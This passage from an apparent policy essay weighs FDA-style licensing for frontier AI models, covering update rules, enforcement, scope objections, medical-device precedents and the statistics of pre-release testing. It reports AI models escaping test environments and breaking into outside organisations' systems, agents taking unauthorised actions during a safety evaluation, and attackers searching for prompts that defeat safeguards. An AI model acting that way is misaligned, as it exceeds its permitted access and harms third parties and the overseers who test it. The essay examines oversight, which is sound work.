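| Finished products | Two, or three with Claude Security | Two or three more | One more |
| Developers | One licence for Anthropic | None | None |

Claude Security, a separate product for businesses, drew on Mythos 5.1's capabilities, and Anthropic might move it to the newer version. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The bank's fine-tuning would use far less than that, so the bank falls outside the compute rule.

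The three versions released between June and November would have needed at least six approvals under the product rule, not counting anything customers built. Under the developer rule, Anthropic would have needed one licence for the whole period. That is much less work, but only because the regulator would no longer decide on individual models.

Testing Fable only with its safeguards on would be risky. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group of outsiders got access to an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity, but people with worse intentions might get round the same restrictions, and the regulator would want to know what they could then do with the model.

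A workable law would probably combine these rules. A developer's spending could determine whether it has to apply for a license, and each underlying model could then need one approval, based on tests with the safeguards on and off. The approval could set different conditions for Fable and Mythos, just as Ozempic and Wegovy have different labels. A separate capability test could cover dangerous models from companies below the spending threshold, if the regulator had a way to find them.

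Updates would still be a problem, but drug regulators have dealt with a similar one for decades. Drug companies move factories, alter inactive ingredients and revise labels, and the FDA sorts these changes by risk. A company needs approval before it sells a drug with a major change, such as most changes to the formula. It files a notice for a moderate change and can usually go ahead after 30 days, or sometimes at once. It lists minor changes in an annual report. A company can strengthen a warning on the label without waiting for the FDA, but it generally needs approval to weaken one.

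An AI law could similarly let Anthropic tighten Fable's safeguards immediately but require permission to loosen them. Anthropic would then have needed approval to let all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. For medical devices, Congress went further in 2022 and allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes what it intends to change and how it will test the result. If it keeps to the plan, it does not need to apply again.

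Plans like these could cover many routine model updates, but it is hard to know which updates are routine. Chemists have a fair idea of which changes to a tablet will affect patients, but a little extra training can give a model an ability that its developer discovers only by testing. The regulator would therefore need at least a short set of tests for every update, even if most updates then went through without a full review.

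### Before training, before internal use or before release

Warner's two bills and most other American proposals focus on the period just before release. In the summer of 2026, two developers disclosed incidents that a pre-release check could easily have missed.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answer to a problem in an internal evaluation. One of them, which had not been released, was more capable than the others, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report that it had failed to act on earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*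 (2026). OpenAI's agents had also entered other outside systems.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). None of the three organisations had noticed. Anthropic had eased the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company running the tests.

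Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing their own goals. Still, the older models continued after finding evidence that the systems were real, while the newest one stopped. The earliest incident was in April, and one of the three models was an internal research model, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

A company would have no reason to seek release approval for a research model it meant to keep to itself. A regulator might eventually have reviewed OpenAI's unreleased model, but only after the damage. In Anthropic's case, earlier approval of the public version might not have helped either, because the company was running its models with weaker safeguards than most customers get. These incidents happened during the kind of testing that a licensing law would require, so a law that applied only at release could add to the danger.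 Government tests carry this risk too. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

Anthropic explained that developers test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". This makes it hard to require approval before internal use, since the regulator would want test results before granting approval, and the developer would need approval to run the tests safely. Drug regulators avoid this problem by relying on animal studies and a trial plan before the first human volunteer takes a drug. An AI regulator could similarly inspect the test environment before a developer puts a new model in it. An inspector could have discovered that Irregular's environment had internet access even if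 they knew nothing about the model.

A developer may train dozens of experimental models, and requiring approval before anyone could use each one would badly slow research. A permit for the company's test environments and internal safeguards would be more practical, with a new review if a model is much more capable than its predecessors. This is another argument for regulating the developer as well as the model. The permit would also cover the case that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, in which a company uses a flawed model to build its successors or guard its own computer systems.

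A requirement to get approval before training, which *Certified Safe* proposes, would apply earlier still. The regulator could check a developer's security at that stage, but it would have to guess what the model will be able to do. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators have had some basis for such guesses, because capability has risen roughly in line with the resources used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. But Caputo also sees growing evidence that developers are relying less on larger pretraining runs to make progress.

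*Certified Safe* also warns that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and Salvador suggests testing partly trained models at intervals to see how predictable their progress is. A regulator could use the results to decide when to halt a training run. These results are weaker evidence than tests of the finished model, so approval before training makes more sense as a check on security than as a judgment about whether the model will be safe.

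### Could a government enforce it?

A company could try to avoid licensing by training a model in secret, but this would be difficult for the largest models. Few firms can pay for such a training run, which takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies renting out computing power may be able to see that a large run is under way. They could not report a developer that uses its own data centres, so the regulator would also need information from chip sellers and power companies. *Certified Safe* lists better tracking of computing power among its three most urgent recommendations.

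Smaller training jobs, such as fine-tuning and distillation, are much easier to hide because they need far less computing power. More efficient algorithms could also let many more organisations train capable models. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was using a model internally without permission. Salvador recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, because employees would often be the only people who knew.

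Foreign developers are a harder problem. An American regulator could stop a foreign company from selling an unlicensed model in the United States, but it could not stop the company from training one. Strict rules might also encourage developers to move their work abroad. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI at home but will struggle to control how the most advanced AI is developed worldwide. Koonin thinks AI is fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses because it is difficult to verify what others are doing with it.

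Drug regulation gives some reason to doubt that countries always drift towards the loosest rules. European countries long had weaker standards for medicines than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe moved towards the American standard. Drug companies wanted to sell in the American market, and AI companies may too. But an unsafe drug sold only in another country mostly harms patients there, while someone abroad can use an unlicensed model to attack computers anywhere. An American licence would still reduce the risks from American developers, which matters a lot while they include several of the leading ones.

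Theft would defeat even a well-run domestic scheme. A company can store a failed drug for years with little danger that anyone will steal and use it. But a model that the regulator has refused to approve still works, and a thief who copies the weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The regulator would therefore have to require the developer to keep a rejected model secure, since refusing approval only keeps a dangerous model from customers and doesn't prevent criminals from stealing it.

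Open-weight models cannot be recalled. When the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies stop selling it. If a developer deletes an open-weight model from its website, the copies people have already downloaded, including any they have modified, will keep working. The regulator could punish the developer or forbid American companies to use the model, but it could not undo the release. Approval would therefore have to rest on what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

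## Can one approval cover all the uses of a general-purpose model?

If a law required Anthropic to get approval for the model behind Fable and Mythos, the regulator would have to decide what the company must prove. Ozempic's first application concerned a single disease. But people can use Fable to write speeches, interpret blood tests, screen job applicants or look for flaws in software, and no application could list everything they will try.

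The scope objection turns this difficulty into an argument:

1. Drug approval weighs benefit against risk for a stated use.
2. A general-purpose model has no single intended use.
3. The harm it causes depends largely on who uses it and how.
4. So a single verdict that the model is "safe" has no clear meaning.

### The critics' case

In the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Thierer and Chilson argue that an agency in charge of every use of AI would have to duplicate the expertise of dozens of existing agencies, and would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. They accept that AI systems share a core of technical knowledge, but argue that judging an AI system for policing takes different expertise from judging one for video games. They also point out that the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies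 such as computers and software. It regulates particular applications, such as cars and medical devices, and otherwise relies on the courts, consumer protection law and competition.

The argument returned in May 2026, after Hassett said the government might require models to be "proven safe". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* asks what "safe" means, who defines it and how long proving it would take. It also argues that any evaluation should count the benefits people lose while they wait. Its main example is the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after the drug reached Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. A regulator that approved AI models one use at a time could cause similar delays in every industry.

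Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls the FDA analogy "fundamentally misplaced" in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). Drugs act on the body, whereas Castro sees AI models as information products, closer to software or publishing. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication and does not make authors ask permission first. The comparison with publishing suits a chatbot better than an agent that can act on its own. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems themselves.

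Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, have developed the objection furthest. Their *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) mostly argued that governments could not enforce licensing as training got cheaper, and that trying would concentrate the industry in fewer companies. It also described a harm that a test of the model alone would miss. If many employers screen résumés with the same model, they may all reject a candidate whom some might have accepted if they had judged independently.

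*AI safety is not a model property* (2024) sets out the premise about users. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, can look just like an ordinary work email. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

The following year, Narayanan and Kapoor extended the example to a whole attack in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The attacker's software finds targets on social media, uses a model to write persuasive messages, and then uses the passwords that victims give away. Each request to the model looks harmless, and only the attacker's software connects them. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email filters can stop phishing regardless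 of who or what wrote the message, and suppliers can screen orders for materials that someone might use in a biological weapon.

### How much depends on the user?

Drug approval centres on a stated use, as the critics say, but some of the FDA's work applies to any use. Animal studies and phase I trials test for toxic effects that could harm any patient, and factory inspections matter whatever disease the drug treats. With opioid painkillers, the FDA also considers the risk that patients will abuse the drug or that someone else will take it. An approval system can therefore allow for uses that no company has applied for, at least when officials know from experience what those uses are.

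A general-purpose model has no single intended use, although developers narrow what people can do with it. They forbid some uses in their terms of service, train models to refuse some requests and sell specialised products such as Claude Security. A regulator could ask for a list of intended uses, like the one on a drug's label. But a short list would leave out most of what people do with the model, and covering the rest would require evidence for hundreds of separate uses.

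The claim that harm depends on the user is much truer of some harms than of others. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whoever asks for it. They also think their argument is weaker for accidents and bias. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions make sense at the model level and others at the level of the product or its setting.

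Narayanan and Kapoor's own discussion of sexual images supports this reply. A model cannot determine whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, so a developer can prevent abuse only by refusing all such requests. They think this is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. The model lacks the context in both cases, but refusing emails would block far more legitimate use. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, a developer could refuse detailed help with the most dangerous techniques and give vetted laboratories a less restricted version, much as Anthropic does with Mythos. Some researchers would lose time, but most users would not notice the restrictions.

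Newer models have also weakened two of the factual claims behind the argument. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on making pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help with known weapons, which makes those obstacles less reassuring. The phishing example assumes that the attacker's software connects the steps. An agent that carries out a whole attack has much more information about what it is doing, although a careful attacker can still split the work into innocent-looking requests.

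The objection is strongest against certifying a model as "safe". *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that developers with full access to their own models still cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. It argues that a government certificate of safety would therefore create "at most a false sense of security". But the FDA does not certify drugs as safe in general either. An AI regulator could make a narrower finding, such as that the model did not help novices with certain laboratory tasks. That finding would have a clear meaning, but it would leave open whether the model gives good medical advice or treats job applicants fairly.

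### Who would play the doctor?

American doctors may also legally prescribe an approved drug for uses that the FDA has not reviewed. This off-label use is common, and many doctors have prescribed Ozempic for weight loss. A supporter of licensing could therefore reply that the drug system has always tolerated uses that the regulator has not reviewed.

Drug regulation can tolerate the gap because other safeguards help to fill it. A doctor who prescribes Ozempic for weight loss holds a professional licence, can check the patient's history and chooses the dose. A pharmacist may catch a dangerous combination of drugs. The patient can sue for malpractice, and an insurer may refuse to pay for a use with little evidence behind it. Much of what the original trials revealed about side effects also still applies.

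Some uses of AI have similar safeguards. A lawyer who drafts a contract with Fable remains responsible to the client, and a bank that connects a model to customers' accounts still has to satisfy bank regulators. Access to Mythos works a little like a prescription, since an organisation has to apply for it. But a prescription is for one patient and one condition, while an organisation with access to Mythos can use it for many tasks.

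A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than building good judgement into the model, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from the same account. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some attackers. But in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor found little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed little about it.

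When someone asks a chatbot for medical advice at home, no doctor or pharmacist reviews the answer. The product's safeguards have to do the prescriber's job, usually without the person's medical records. With an open-weight model, the user can remove those safeguards, and the developer cannot see how the model is used afterward.

Courts may eventually develop something like malpractice law for AI. One tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* (2026). In one, a Florida pastor blames a pulmonary embolism on ChatGPT's medical advice. In another, a father alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son through violent "missions" that ended in suicide. Malpractice courts can compare a doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done, but no profession has yet set a comparable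 standard for chatbots.

Off-label prescribing also puts the risk mainly on the patient, who can discuss it with the doctor beforehand. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack had no say in how the attacker used the model. The comparison with off-label drugs therefore supports licensing where a professional or a regulated business stands between the model and the person it might harm, but it offers little support when the concern is public chatbots, open-weight models or deliberate misuse.

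### How regulators treat medical AI

The FDA already regulates medical products that run on general-purpose models. Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, though some kinds are exempt. The FDA judges that intention largely by what the company claims. A general chatbot that answers a question about chest pain is normally not a device if its developer does not market it for medical use. But a company that builds an app on the same model and advertises it as a treatment for depression is selling a device. So the same model could give the same answer in two products, only one of which needs the FDA's permission.

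Oddly, this rule let the public ask general chatbots almost any medical question before companies could sell many chatbots advertised as good at answering them. In September 2026 MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that consumer tools were proliferating while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, mentions a partial exception, UpDoc, which the FDA had cleared the year before. Its voice agent talks to patients but has only a limited role.

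The FDA is trying a looser approach in a 2026 pilot for digital health products. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company whose device lacks authorisation for a given use can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including approval before sale. The company is expected to collect data on the device's performance, regularly report problems and progress, and eventually apply for authorisation in the normal way.

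The pilot still ties each device to an intended use. Each device must aim to improve patients' health in one of four areas, such as diabetes and kidney disease, or depression and anxiety. It must work alongside outpatient care that a clinician supervises, and must not present a potential for serious risk. The exemption applies only within a linked federal payment programme, so a company that also wants to sell the device outside that programme needs ordinary authorisation. The FDA plans to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each area.

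The FDA (2026) announced the first participant in its digital device pilot on 22 July. Four companies have now joined, two of which use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. These two are Cadence Solutions, whose software helps clinicians adjust medication for adults with high blood pressure, and Limbic, a mental health company. Innolitics believes Limbic's product, Unpacked, is the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge.

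In August the FDA asked for advice on how to review such devices more generally. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and does not change any rules. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the main ideas. The FDA would evaluate the finished product that the user sees, for its intended use. It would rate the risk by how independently the device acts, from giving information to working without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The tests would loosely follow a doctor's training. A device would first go through benchmark tests of its knowledge and safety, and the company might then try it on real patient records, have clinicians check its answers or run a clinical study.

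These tests cannot cover every conversation, because generative AI devices may accept open-ended questions and give different answers to similar ones (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

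The discussion paper also deals with a device maker's dependence on someone else's model. A model's developer could give the FDA a confidential "master file" on its architecture, the sources of its training data and its commitments about updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the developer could take part without becoming the sponsor of any device. But the scheme would be voluntary, so a developer could decline and leave device makers to test the model as best they could.

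The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants the FDA to limit its oversight of AI to medical devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), its October response to the paper, the Chamber supported the two scales of risk but insisted that "device" should not include tools outside the legal definition. General chatbots would then stay outside the system, however many people used them for medical advice.

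Britain may go further towards staged approval. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) presents the advice of a commission that the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator, set up in 2025. On 10 September 2026 the commission recommended that new medical AI models start work under close supervision and tight limits, and get fuller authorisation after they have shown that they are safe and perform well in practice. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that early deployments could be with health providers that can show they are ready for AI.

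The commission also wants regulators to keep monitoring these products for as long as they are in use. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired its technology group, explained that generative AI can change after deployment, so "we can't rely on a single point of approval". The commission is only advisory, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which published the full recommendations, said that a government response would follow separately.

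A provisional licence that requires supervision, like a learner driver's, suits a model that reads scans in a few hospitals, because radiologists can compare its answers with their own. Nobody could supervise a general chatbot this way across all its uses. A regulator could still stage access by letting a few organisations use a new model first and allowing wider release if nothing serious went wrong. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar with Mythos 5. The early users would reveal some uses the developer had not expected, but carefully chosen organisations are unlikely to reveal how criminals would use the model.

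### Six harms and three questions

Medical regulators can rely on intended use because they review products for particular patients. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a specific setting, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will meet. "Upstream" safety concerns the model in any setting, including whether it can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A licence for the underlying model makes most sense for upstream harms, especially those that no other regulator covers.

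| Harm | Is it a property of the model? | Can anyone test for it before release? | Does another regulator cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Largely, though an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory | Partly | Partly, through controls on pathogens and laboratories |
| Cyberattack | The ability is, but the harm depends on the user | The ability, yes; the balance of harm and benefit, no | Partly, through criminal law and security rules for some industries |
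| Loss of control | Largely, together with the model's tools and permissions | Partly, but a model may behave differently in tests | No |
| Self-harm by users | Partly; the product's design and the user's state also matter | Partly, with simulated conversations | Only for products that count as medical devices |
| Discrimination | Partly, but much depends on the decision and the people affected | Mainly in the place where someone will use it | Yes, in employment, credit, housing and public benefits |
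| Job loss | No | No | No regulator approves technology on this ground |

Regulators could reasonably address the risk of biological weapons through approval of the model itself. Every customer gets a model with the same underlying knowledge, and a single successful attacker could do enormous harm. Controls on pathogens and laboratories make an attack harder, but they do not limit how much help an AI model may give.

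Cyberattacks are a harder case for a regulator because the same ability helps defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software, which lets programmers fix the flaws before attackers find them. A regulator's tests could show that Mythos finds such flaws, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more. That depends partly on who gets the model first and how quickly hospitals and power companies repair their systems. Setting conditions on access would therefore make more sense than simply approving or rejecting the model.

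Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe of this kind the most speculative of the risks they discuss, partly because organisations would expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before they let it make important decisions. But the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests, before any customer had decided how far to trust the models. They suggest that customers' caution would come too late to prevent some failures, though they do not show that a catastrophe is likely.

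The FDA's rules leave a gap in protection against self-harm. A company needs the agency's permission to market an app as a treatment for depression, but not to offer a general chatbot that a depressed teenager treats as a therapist. Developers can test how a model responds to someone in distress, but age checks and how long the product remembers a conversation may matter as much as the model, so a regulator would need to look at the whole product.

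Existing regulators are better placed to handle discrimination. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that they were applying their sectors' rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits long before ChatGPT. A model may have a general bias, but whether an employer has broken the law depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer used the results. Regulators who look at one employer at a time could still miss Narayanan and Kapoor's rejected candidate, because each company's hiring process might be defensible even though their shared model kept the same person out of all of them.

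Licensing is unsuited to dealing with job loss. Job loss results from decisions by thousands of employers, and a safer and more reliable model might replace more workers. The FDA would not reject a pill for putting surgeons out of work. A legislature might choose to slow automation or support people who lose their jobs, but it could not decide which to do by testing a model.

### A licence for catastrophic risks only

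One reply to the scope objection is that licensing could cover only a few catastrophic harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave the rest to other regulators. Altman leaned toward this in his 2023 testimony. In the passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, he wanted the safety standards to focus on "dangerous capability evaluations". The five senators who proposed an AI Safety Review Office in 2024 also limited their proposal to a short list of weapons and cyber threats.

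The table suggests that one approval can't deal with all the risks that some supporters have hoped licensing would address. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, an October 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice, presented licensing as a way to deal with both present-day and future risks.

A narrow licence would limit the regulator to questions it could try to answer. Officials would test, for example, whether the model gave serious help with a biological weapon, and set conditions on its release. They would not judge whether it wrote good contracts or screened job applicants fairly. This largely answers Thierer and Chilson's objection, because the agency would need experts in a few specific dangers instead of every industry. The agency would also avoid declaring the model safe in general.

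The FDA can accept severe side effects from a cancer drug because it knows what patients stand to gain, but an AI regulator that examined only catastrophic harms would have no benefits to weigh against them. The law would have to set a maximum acceptable risk or tell officials how to take a model's wider benefits into account. Otherwise officials might be too cautious, for the reason the article in Out of Control gives about the FDA: people blame the agency when an approved drug does harm, but seldom when a useful one arrives late.

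Narayanan and Kapoor would still object that restricting models gains too little time. In 2023 they thought licensing could delay the spread of a capability by a few years at most. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they put the gap between the best closed models and publicly available ones at a few months. They would rather spend money on resilience, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger computer security for schools, hospitals and power grids.

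They do see some value in testing models before release, since it could give defenders time to prepare. A narrow licence could serve the same purpose if the government used the delay to warn hospitals and get software fixed. It would be much less effective at keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently, because one cheaper training method or foreign open-weight model could defeat it.

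Even a successful narrow licence would leave several problems uncovered:

- Self-harm and bad medical advice from general chatbots would remain outside it, and no existing regulator approves those products. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) proposes a dedicated AI regulator that would set standards for how products behave without licensing them. A regulator of this kind could require protections for children and people in crisis.
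- Harms that come from many organisations using the same model would be hard for any one sector's regulator to see. They include identical hiring decisions and, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2023, a few developers' power to influence what people think and may say.
- A harm that nobody put on the list would escape. Carpenter and Ezell count deep uncertainty about what AI might do among the main reasons why drug-style approval fits it badly. The law could let officials add new risks, but a long enough list would bring back the agency for everything that Thierer and Chilson fear.
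- Job losses would need a political response of a different kind.

Agreeing on the list of risks would be hard. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, finds little consensus on which harms AI regulation can and should address. A company might also advertise a narrow approval as proof that its product was safe for everything. In the United States, dietary supplements that make certain health claims must carry a notice that the FDA has not evaluated those claims. An AI licence could similarly require a plain statement of which risks the regulator had examined.

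Leaving the other harms to existing agencies works only if those agencies can learn enough about the models. A bank regulator or an employment commission has no general right to a developer's test results, and the bank or employer using the model may not have them either. Congress could solve part of this by requiring developers to submit something like the FDA's master file as a condition of the licence. The developer would file its evidence once, and each agency could consult the parts relevant to its work. A health regulator would still have to decide whether a particular device was fit for patients, but it could draw on more than what the developer chose to publish.

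## Could tests before release show that a model is safe enough?

Even a licence that covered only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would depend on tests. Before approving the model behind Fable and Mythos, officials would need evidence that it was very unlikely to contribute to any of these. Developers already test their models before release, but these tests, called evaluations, provide a different kind of evidence from a drug trial.

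### How an evaluation differs from a drug trial

In a phase III trial of a diabetes drug, researchers assign each patient at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. With enough patients, the two groups will be alike on average in age, weight and anything else that might affect the result. If liver damage is then clearly more common in the drug group, the drug is almost certainly the cause. Reviewers also know to check the liver, because most drug harms are familiar. Carpenter and Ezell mention that cancer medicine has a subfield devoted to the harm its drugs do to the heart.

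An AI evaluation usually has no comparison group. Testers check whether the model can do something, such as break into a practice network, or whether it will comply with a dangerous request. Officials must then work out for themselves how much harm would follow, which depends on how many people will try to misuse the model, what they could have done without it and how good their targets' defences are.

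Drug regulators also use indirect measures, such as semaglutide's effect on A1c, an indicator of average blood sugar, which Novo Nordisk measured. But doctors have followed diabetics for decades and know that high blood sugar is associated with damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Nobody has comparable records linking a model's score on a hacking test to the number of hospitals that criminals later attack.

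A regulator could get closer to a drug trial by giving a model to a random half of a group of novices and setting everyone the same laboratory tasks. The difference in the two halves' results would show how much the model helps. But the tasks would have to be harmless substitutes for weapons work, and the volunteers would probably be less determined than a terrorist.

Developers also hire people to attack their models, a practice known as red teaming. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators use, in which a bank calculates whether it would survive a crisis. Both kinds of test tend to cover scenarios that somebody has already imagined. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 crash didn't include a steep enough fall in house prices.

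### Harms without known odds

A life insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die this year, but not which ones. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of risk from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but have no basis for assigning them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think it is an open question whether anyone can assign useful probabilities to the harms of AI.

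An AI-assisted biological attack is a known risk, but there are too few past attacks to estimate its probability from. One expert might put the chance that a given model leads to such an attack at 1%, and another at 0.01%. Neither would be obviously wrong, and a drug-style trial with 3,000 volunteers could not show which estimate is closer.

There may also be harms that nobody has listed. Carpenter and Ezell borrow the term "radical uncertainty" for this, and warn against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst possible. But they also warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine a catastrophe. A regulator should consider how people would respond to a disaster and limit the damage.

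### What a clean test result proves

Some failures happen often enough to count, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a common medicine. Suppose testers try n independent prompts and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

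If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Among a million patients, there could still be up to 1,000 reactions.

A popular AI service gets far more use than any drug. Suppose people use one a billion times a day and it makes a serious mistake once in every 100 million uses. It would make ten serious mistakes a day, or 3,650 a year. To show that the rate was no higher than this, testers would need to run 300 million prompts without a serious mistake.

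| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Software could send 300 million prompts, but somebody has to judge the answers. A person who read one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would get through 120,000, so 2,500 people would need a year to read them all. Another model could judge the answers, but it would make mistakes too. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, people would have about 30,000 false alarms to check. If it missed some real failures, a test that found none would be weaker evidence of safety.

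The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will ask. Testers who reword 100 questions 30 times each have 3,000 prompts, but these may provide little more evidence than 100 independent prompts, which would put the upper bound at 3%.

These assumptions fail when someone attacks the model. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million gets past its safeguards. Ordinary users would hardly ever enter that prompt, but an attacker will search for it, perhaps with software that tries thousands of variations, and can then reuse it or post it online. Among people who have the prompt, the failure rate is then close to 100%, whatever rate the testers measured. By contrast, a drug that damages the liver in one patient in a thousand does not become more dangerous because someone is searching for the patients at risk.

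Red teaming deals with part of this problem, because testers search for weaknesses as attackers would. If ten experts try for a month and fail, the safeguards are probably hard to break. But thousands of people may try after release, and they will have much longer.

Tests are therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. They are most reassuring when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. If skilled testers can't get useful weapons advice from it with all its safeguards off, a criminal probably can't either. That argument gets weaker as models improve. It no longer worked for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic thought could help with known weapons, so the case for release had to rest on safeguards and on limits to who could use the model.

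### How sure should a regulator be?

Suppose a safe model would bring a benefit B, an unsafe one would cause a loss L, and refusing approval would bring neither. If s is the probability that the model is safe, approving it is worth sB − (1 − s)L on average. This is more than zero when

s > L/(L + B).

If the loss would be nine times the benefit (L = 9B), the regulator should approve a model that is more than 90% likely to be safe. If L = 999B, it should insist on more than 99.9%.

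The benefit is the gain over what people already have. People waiting for a new version of Fable can usually keep using the old one, so an update may bring only a small benefit while the possible loss is as large as ever. If the update brought a tenth of the original benefit, B, and the loss stayed at 9B, the required probability would rise from 90% to about 99%.

Suppose two officials agree that a model is 97% likely to be safe but disagree about how bad an unsafe one would be. The official who thinks L = 9B would approve it, while the one who thinks L = 999B would refuse. More tests of the model might not settle the disagreement, because L depends largely on how much damage people outside the laboratory could do and how well others could contain it. If the regulator sets no upper limit on L, the required probability approaches 100% and it can never approve anything. If it counts only losses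 that it can estimate, it may ignore the catastrophes that led people to propose licensing. The law itself would therefore have to set a maximum acceptable risk.

Estimating s is hard too, because it depends on how likely the model was to be safe before testing and on what share of unsafe models the tests would catch. The share of tests that a model passes is therefore not an estimate of s. If 50 of 100 models are unsafe, every safe model passes, and the tests catch 80% of the unsafe ones, then 50 safe models and 10 unsafe ones will pass. A model that passes is then 83% likely to be safe, which is not enough even when L = 9B. If the tests catch 99% of unsafe models instead, a model that passes is 99% likely to be safe, which is enough when L = 9B but not when L = 999B.

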